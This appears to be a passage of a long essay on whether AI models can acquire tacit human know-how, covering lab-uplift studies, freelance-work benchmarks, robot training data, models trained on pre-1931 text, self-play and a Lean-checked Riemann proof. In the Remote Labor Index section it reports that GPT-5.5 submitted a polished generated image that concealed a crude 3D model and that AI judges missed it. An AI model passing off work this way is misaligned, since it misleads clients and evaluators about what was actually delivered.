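Collins admits that he chose a case that suited his argument, a new technique that nobody had learned as a student. He also accepts that a laboratory could in principle reinvent the laser without reading anything. Written accounts also improved, since people can write down more of what matters once they discover it. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, though one American team still began by phoning its authors.

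Russian scientists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, but Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the result until 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

### Tacit knowledge that models already have

Knowledge that people can't put into words may still leave traces in what they write. Collins gives the example of algebra, where pupils must know that an *x* means the same in chalk as in print, though no teacher explains this. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that most of them couldn't state, and language models learned to follow the same rules from examples.

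This weakens a claim Collins made later. In a 2010 book, which Taber (2013) reviewed, Collins argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person, and that it explains why people can do things that depend on reading a social situation while animals and machines can't. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he compared science to learning a language or a culture. But pretraining has turned out to be best at language, so the comparison no longer suggests that machines can't acquire scientific know-how.

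Collins's point about bodies holds up better. Collins and Evans's *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* treats the embodied skill of building and handling equipment as crucial in scientific disputes, and a model gets no practice at that skill by reading.

### Written questions and real laboratories

Two biology studies seem to disagree about how much practical knowledge models have. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virology experts wrote its 279 questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1 per cent on the 107 questions that don't need images. Leading models have outscored experts on tests of this kind.

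The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested novices in a real laboratory. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed a core set of three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance.

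Both results can be right because they measure different things. In the written test, an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and phrased the question in technical terms. A novice has to do all of that, then judge whether the answer makes sense and apply it by hand. If novices notice and describe half of the problems they run into, and carry out half of the advice properly, even a model that was always right would help them solve only a quarter of their problems.

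*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this explanation, because its participants answered questions on a computer, which took no manual skill, and access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Access made no clear difference, however, on one test that required long written answers.

The laboratory trial doesn't rule out that models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the actual rates were too low for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62.

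The trial also doesn't show that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to pick up by watching. But more than half of the people without models completed the task that the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, which is a factual mistake. The trial tested what novices could get out of models, so it doesn't show whether a model that could do the physical work itself would have done better. All these models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

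### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests what AI agents can do by themselves on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

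The researchers first tried scoring the work against detailed checklists. These often failed, because a design could meet every point and still fall below professional standards. So the judges had to rely on a sense of quality that they could apply but not fully spell out. The index therefore partly tests whether models have picked up that kind of tacit knowledge.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Many submissions were incomplete or looked like a child's drawing. By mid-2026 the best result was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for the model of that name, up from 17.9 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

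Part of the rise came from better test conditions. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Still, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months shows that models can learn much of what professionals know without working alongside them.

A pass mark can make steady progress look sudden. This may be why the last step looks like a jump, with the success rate more than doubling from one version to the next. When Mazeika and colleagues compared agents' work in pairs, they found steady improvement even though almost every project failed.

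AI's ability to judge work seems to have lagged behind its ability to produce it, at least until mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models' projects. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was meant to show its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. Spotting this required opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI judges did poorly.

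The index also leaves out work that involves teamwork, talking with the client or physical labour, where unwritten knowledge may matter most. Even in the projects it covers, the agents still could not do some things in mid-2026 that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

### The gap in robot data

Models have had the least data to learn from on bodily skill. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated the gap in an August 2025 editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. A person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large model, while the largest comparable set of robot data that Goldberg knew of lasted about one year. People had made that data by steering robots through tasks by remote control.

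Simulation and YouTube videos were obvious substitutes, but both had problems. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but small errors in friction or contact ruin it for handling objects, where a difference of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't extract precise finger movements from ordinary 2D footage.

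Since then, companies have collected far more by recording people instead of robots. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and said that data no longer limited robotics. That claim was premature, as the company later admitted that GEN-0 wasn't good enough for commercial use, according to The Robot Report. Its successor, GEN-1, learned from half a million hours, and Generalist AI calls it a step change that still "does not solve all tasks".

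In July, Xiaomi (2026) described a model trained on 100,000 hours of data from hand-held grippers and 7,200 hours from real robots in homes. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) mentions Dyna-2, a system that used a million hours of human video. NVIDIA has a collection of the same size, and *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company released a tenth of it in November.

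| Source of data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's robots in homes | 7,200 | 0.8 |
| Goldberg's largest robot dataset, 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Xiaomi's hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist AI's GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna-2, or NVIDIA's full collection | 1 million | 114 |
| YouTube | about 307 million | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a large model | about 877 million | 100,000 |

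The gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 900 in little over a year if recordings of people count, but it has hardly changed if only robots' own movements count, as in Goldberg's original comparison. The true gap is probably somewhere in between. O'Shei points out that video doesn't record touch or the forces in a joint, and *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that robots and people move differently, which can limit how much a robot learns from watching hands.

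Recordings of people do help, though. *EgoScale* (2026) describes models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video. Each doubling of the footage reduced their error in predicting human movements by about the same amount, and real robots that used the models also improved. The method also needed matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by further training on robots.

General models may need less of this data than roboticists expected. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test with simulated robots, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. Handling objects is easier in simulation than in reality, but the result suggests that a model can work out some of what a robot should do from what it learned elsewhere.

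### The market for demonstrations

Collecting this kind of knowledge has become a business. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work and whose customers include three leading AI labs. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, Generalist AI gives people wearable pincers that record small movements during manual tasks. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies data to developers of language models, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year.

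Filming costs about 100 yuan an hour, and preparing the footage for training costs another 500 to 700 yuan, according to an industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). At those prices, a million hours would cost 600 to 800 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. Matching the 100,000 years of text and images would cost about 530 to 700 billion yuan, or between $75 billion and $100 billion, and would require about 440,000 people to film for 2,000 hours each. Companies could spread this enormous project over several years.

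Office work can be cheaper to buy because the files already exist. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers sold samples of their past work for $41 on average, although the projects in the final set had cost clients about $630 each. Those files were for testing models, but developers could buy similar ones for training. A finished file doesn't show the drafts a professional rejected, so capturing the unwritten knowledge would require recording people as they work.

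### How suddenly the missing knowledge could arrive

The written record was an overhang. People had accumulated it over centuries and put much of it online, so developers could copy it in bulk. But most unwritten knowledge exists only in people's memories and skills, and an hour of demonstration takes someone an hour to give. It will therefore probably be supplied gradually, even if the total turns out to be very large. The EgoScale results also suggest this, since each equal gain required twice as much footage as the last.

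Existing video is the main exception. If someone found a reliable way to recover precise movements from ordinary film, YouTube's 35,000 years of video would become useful almost at once. That is about 300 times as much as the largest first-person collections contain, or a little over eight doublings. EgoScale covered just over four doublings, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. If its pattern continued through the next eight, using all of YouTube would reduce the error by about twice as much as EgoScale's increase did. The gain would be large and could come quickly, but it would mostly be in physical skill, whereas the sharp left turn is supposed to extend to nearly every field.

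Working robots could also speed up data collection. Goldberg describes a "data flywheel", in which robots collect data while doing useful work and the data makes them better at it. His company's package sorters gathered 22 years of data in four years. A million robots working 20 hours a day would record nearly 2,300 years of experience every day and reach 100,000 years in about six weeks. Much of that experience would be repetitive, because a robot used to sort parcels would mostly record parcel sorting.

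In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects robots to develop as language models did, first by imitating people on a large scale and then by practising in simulation. That path could be fast, and a software update could spread a skill from one robot to every other robot of the same design. But somebody would first have to build a million robots and find useful work for them, so people would probably see this acceleration coming.

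## What models trained only on old texts show

More books and robot data would give models more of what people already know, but would not show what a model can add to that knowledge by itself. This is hard to find out with a modern model. One that explains general relativity well was trained on thousands of explanations, so nobody can tell how much of its answer is original. A model trained only on text from before a discovery can't have copied that discovery.

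Researchers can train two copies of the same network, one on old text and one on modern text, so that any difference in ability comes from the text. They can also train larger and larger networks on the same old text to measure how much more a better learner gets from the same record of culture.

### Why a modern model can't stand in

Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is much cheaper than training one only on old texts. But according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it doesn't reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

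Disguising the subject works better, but it also shows how much a model depends on recognising a famous story. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right in 87 per cent of trials when it saw the real names, but in 48 per cent, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced them. Even with the names replaced, it got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable even with different letters.

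The researchers had invented two of the five cases, so the model couldn't have read about them. Yet it scored 83 per cent on those two when the names were included and 25 per cent when they weren't. The names must have contained clues, so memory probably explains only part of the drop.

### Talkie and its modern twin

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest model built to learn only from old texts (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that cutoff because later works were still under copyright in the United States. They also trained a model of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computation.

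The twin trained on modern text did better on average. The gap was largest on tests of knowledge, and it shrank by about half when the team removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. So nearly a century of additional writing gave a network of this size many more facts but improved its basic language and arithmetic skills little. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

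The wording of the tests matters too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed questions that depended on modern life and had a modern model rewrite the rest in an older setting. For example, "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

| Model | Training text | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
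|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 65.9 per cent | 54.0 per cent |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.8 per cent | 41.2 per cent |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 49.8 per cent | 52.3 per cent |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1914 | 36.1 per cent | 40.0 per cent |
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 32.3 per cent | 36.0 per cent |

On questions rewritten with older scenes and phrasing, Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie fell from 16 points to less than 2. Qwen3-4B's score dropped by about 12 points, while talkie's rose by less than 3. Each model does better in the style it learned from, but unfamiliar wording explains little of talkie's low score. Talkie is weak by current standards. On the original questions, it only matched GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters.

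### Events and inventions after 1930

Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model, in bits per byte of text. Each extra bit halves a text's probability, so a rise of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about 1,000 times less probable. Talkie's figure rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoff in several models trained on old text, while a modern model's figure stayed nearly flat.

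Models trained only on old texts assign low probability to sentences about later events. This confirms that they mostly lack later knowledge, but it is a poor measure of foresight. A model might assign low probability to a sentence about a satellite launch because nobody in 1930 expected one, or because it has rarely seen the words together.

When asked directly about the future, talkie gives odd answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026, though the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. It rated a second world war unlikely but listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints.

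The steamship answer may repeat much older predictions. *Chronologic* (2026) points out that talkie's training text spans a century, and that training on all of it doesn't guarantee that a model learns to distinguish between decades. Talkie was only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. Recent reasoning models, trained on old books as well as modern histories, scored above 90 per cent on questions about the past, far higher than talkie did.

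Programming is a better test of what a model can add, because Python didn't exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave their models a few example programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than those trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a program that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and changed a plus to a minus to make a program that moved them back.

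That is a small step beyond the examples, but talkie could not have memorized it. Larger models trained on the same text also did slowly and steadily better, which suggests that model size was part of the limit. The team wants to run similar tests on real inventions from after the cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

### Bad scans and leaks from later years

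Bad scans make these models look less capable than they would if trained on clean copies of the same texts. Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so the training text has to come from scanned pages, and older scanning software makes many mistakes. It turned "Because" into "J)ecause" in one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from such text as from copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 per cent. Newer software reads pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

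Leaks have the opposite effect. A modern preface to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue can put later knowledge into the training text. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and it had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model to journals that the catalogue dated by their first volume. The training text was supposed to stop in 1913, but later volumes covered the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

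Luo and colleagues also asked the models about specific events. The chat version of talkie showed some knowledge of about nine of the 1,025 later events (0.9 per cent). But it could say something correct about only 53 per cent of the earlier events, so it would presumably miss many leaked ones too. If it recalled both kinds equally well, the true share of leaked events would be nearer 1.7 per cent. A leak of that size hardly matters for a test of everyday reasoning, but in a test of whether a model can discover relativity, a single leaked popular article could supply the answer.

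Modern models also helped turn talkie into a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its answers during training, and talkie trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites. In a post also called *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) therefore distinguishes the chatbot from the underlying model, which learned only from the old text.

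Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by training their model only on answers taken from old documents. The answers used only words from the source passage and a short list of common words like "the". A modern model still wrote some of the questions.

### Other models of the past

Hobbyists and academics have built many models like talkie since 2025. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes building one with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918. The table compares some of the English-language models on a multiple-choice test of school science, with two modern models at the bottom.

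| Model | Parameters | Dates of the text | Easier science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1800 to 1875 | 30.3 per cent |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1837 to 1899 | 33.9 per cent |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | Before 1900 | 36.7 per cent |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700 to 1913 | 43.3 per cent |
| talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931 | 55.8 per cent |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | Up to 2019 | 50.8 per cent |
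| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Up to 2025 | 77.4 per cent |

Guessing among four answers would score about 25 per cent, so the smallest models had learned very little science. Scores rise with later cutoffs, but the models with later cutoffs are mostly larger and were trained on more text, so the table can't separate the effect of culture from that of size. Ranke-4B, a 2025 project by economic historians, is better suited to separating them because its models all have 4 billion parameters, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing the earliest with the latest would roughly measure how 33 more years of writing affect a model of the same size.

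### Could a model of 1911 discover general relativity?

The best-known test of this kind, proposed by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis described it as a test of general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

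Tom Zahavy, also at DeepMind, expects language models to fail. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from Einstein's description of discovery, in which a scientist leaps from experience to a set of basic assumptions and then works out what follows from them. Zahavy thinks models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at working out consequences. But Einstein had very few observations that called for a new theory of gravity, so there was hardly a pattern to find, and nobody can deduce a basic assumption from other statements. Zahavy concludes that language models can't make the leap, and that AI would need to simulate the physical world to make it.

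The 1911 test wouldn't quite settle this, because Einstein had already published the main idea in 1907, when he proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. In 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read both papers, though it would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and the right equations, which took Einstein years. To test whether a model could come up with the main idea itself, developers would need a cutoff before 1907 and more than English text, since Einstein published in German.

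Machina Mirabilis, an early attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla, used a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla described experiments to it that physicists could already do, such as shining light on metal to release electrons. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which already contains much of the insight the model was meant to reach. Zhang reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics without connecting the facts.

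Artificial worlds avoid the problem of leaks. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. This supports Zahavy's doubts, though the model had learned only from orbits, without any written physics.

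### What success or failure would mean

If a model with a clean 1911 cutoff produced general relativity, it would be hard to argue that text predictors can only pass on what people have already found. The result wouldn't by itself suggest a jump, since a human got from the same knowledge to the same theory in four years. How long the model took and how many other discoveries it made on the way would be more informative. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) adds that if AIs could rediscover old theories but found no comparable new ones, the obstacle might lie in physics, because the remaining theories may be too complicated or too hard to test.

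A failure by any model built so far proves very little. Nobody expects a network of Talkie's size to make discoveries in physics, not even its twin, which was trained on text about relativity and everything since. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed. A long list of smaller inventions would be a fairer test than one work of genius, because a model could get some of them right.

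A failure by a model trained only on old text would be informative if the same system, trained on modern text, could make real discoveries, as the strongest models of 2026 have done in mathematics. There may not be enough old text to train a system that capable. Levine and colleagues planned a model at the level of GPT-3 for the summer of 2026, and think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match the original ChatGPT. By comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Developers could make up some of the difference by training on the old text repeatedly, or by training the model on mathematics with a proof checker, which would correct its reasoning without giving it any information about the twentieth century.

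## Self-play and automated search beyond human knowledge

A model that only reads has to draw anything new out of what people have written, but a system that can also test its ideas can learn from the results. The usual method is the loop that Pope described, with a verifier as the judge. The system proposes many answers, then keeps or trains on those that pass. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only seconds to confirm that 89 and 97 do.

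### Learning Go without human games

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017). It started with the rules of Go and random moves, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by imitating human players.

Its neural network took a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before every move, a search program used these to explore 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds, and usually found a stronger move than the network alone would have produced. The program played both sides until the game ended and the rules determined the winner. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to what the search had found, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and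 the process repeated.

| Training time | Games against itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | | Stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| 3 days | 4.9 million | Beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |
| 40 days, with a larger network | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 |

AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, is the most informative opponent because it used much the same method but also learned from human games. So by the end of training, a program with no human knowledge was no longer at a disadvantage against one that had it.

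DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later favored previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say that it accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days.

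Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can work out the exact effect of every move. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play more than eight games a second without waiting for real-world results. Its network never learned everything the search could find. The fully trained network had a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

### Search with language models

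A Go program can start from random moves because almost any series of legal moves leads to a finished game with a winner. But random typing almost never produces a working computer program, let alone one that improves on what experts have written. For most problems, the search therefore needs candidates informed by prior knowledge, which a language model can propose.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, used a language model to rewrite short programs and kept those that scored best. In one eight-dimensional grid, it found 512 points with no three in a line, while the largest such set previously known had 496.

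Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code. A person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and a second program that scores any answer (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve gives Google's Gemini models some earlier programs from its collection, along with their scores, and prompts the models to propose a change. It then runs and scores the changed program, and adds promising programs to the collection for use in later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The search doesn't change the language model, so its discoveries are stored in the collection of programs.

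AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method, found 56 years later, was the first to take fewer than 49 while working for ordinary numbers and being usable as a building block for larger matrices.

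The saving compounds in larger matrices because the method can be applied at each level. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has five levels, so the saving is about 10 per cent. AlphaEvolve's version relied on complex numbers, which take more work to multiply. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version without them.

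Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering the best known value on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has also had practical uses, proposing quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones and a circuit that is now part of the design of Google's next AI chips.

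Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaEvolve depends heavily on what people already knew. It needs only thousands of samples and does better as its language models improve, whereas FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. So a model that has learned more from people, or makes better use of what it learned, searches more efficiently. People still have to choose the problem and write a program to score the solutions, so AlphaEvolve can't be used on problems that require manual experiments.

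### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the language model by strengthening whatever led to answers that a verifier accepted. This training produced the reasoning models of 2024 and later. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. If it only improves reliability, pretraining still limits what the model can do, which would support the view that models depend on a single harvest of human culture.

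Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure known as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Afterwards, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average scores are then as follows:

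| Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 54 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 100 | 93 per cent | 50 per cent |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the original model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, the largest model's original version solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In another training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because in one set of 25 hard problems that the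 original model had answered correctly, the researchers found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24.

In their experiments, practice did not add abilities to a model, but training it on worked solutions from a stronger model did.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already good, the range of problems the model could solve hardly grew or even shrank, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that this kind of training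 can take a model beyond its original abilities, provided the problems come in a suitable order.

These findings can be reconciled. When Yue and colleagues compared training methods, their models usually had 8 attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of any success in 8, so it will usually learn nothing from that problem. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to 1 in 10, it has a 57 per cent chance of at least one success in 8. Longer, more varied or better-ordered training could therefore teach a model to solve problems that it wouldn't learn to solve in a short run.

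Pass@k can also understate the importance of reliability, because errors compound over many steps, as in the threshold argument. A model that gets each step right half the time would complete a 100-step proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, but at 99 per cent it would succeed more than a third of the time. Reinforcement learning that made this difference would let the model find proofs it would in practice never have found otherwise, without teaching it any new kind of step. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about short problems, their result doesn't limit what a trained model can discover by combining many steps.

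### Problems that a model sets for itself

This kind of training needs a large supply of problems, and people have written a limited number with answers that a computer can check. Andrew Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this limit in *Absolute Zero* (2025) by having one model both set the problems and solve them. The model writes a short program, then has to predict the program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

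The model gets the most reward for setting problems that it can only just solve. A problem it solves in 1 of 8 attempts gives a reward of 7/8, one it solves in 7 of 8 gives 1/8, and one it always or never solves gives nothing. This keeps the difficulty rising with the model's ability to solve problems, much as AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of its own strength.

On tests of mathematics and programming, the resulting models performed about as well as, or better than, similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems. This is a small version of the self-play that Karpathy wanted to see in language models. But the "zero" in the name refers only to the problems, since the model had already been pretrained on human writing and could draw on it when it set its first problem.

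It is also harder to tell whether such practice teaches a model anything useful. In Go, a player who beats stronger opponents is by definition better at the game, but a model could write harder and harder puzzles about code without learning anything anyone else would want to know.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Lean gives formal mathematics a verifier as strict as the rules of Go, and in 2026 AI used it to prove results that mathematicians had sought for decades. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 proposal that the zeros of a certain function, which determine how prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and a more general version of it, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

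Outside mathematicians and programmers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. Experts had already made sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That check still depends on people, because a proof checker can't detect a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one.

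The proof draws on a great deal of human work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem that mathematicians had already solved long before. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the difficulty lies in one estimate about prime numbers, and the steps from there to the hypothesis are well understood. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and saw how two ideas might fit together in a simplified setting before Claude took the lead.

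The proof is new largely in how it combines known tools. One is the theta lift, which turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. To deal with primes up to *x*, the proof needs a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, a length Claude suggested. For primes up to a million, that would be about 1,000 lifts.

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador adds in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that as late as October Tao thought it was beyond current AI. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could.

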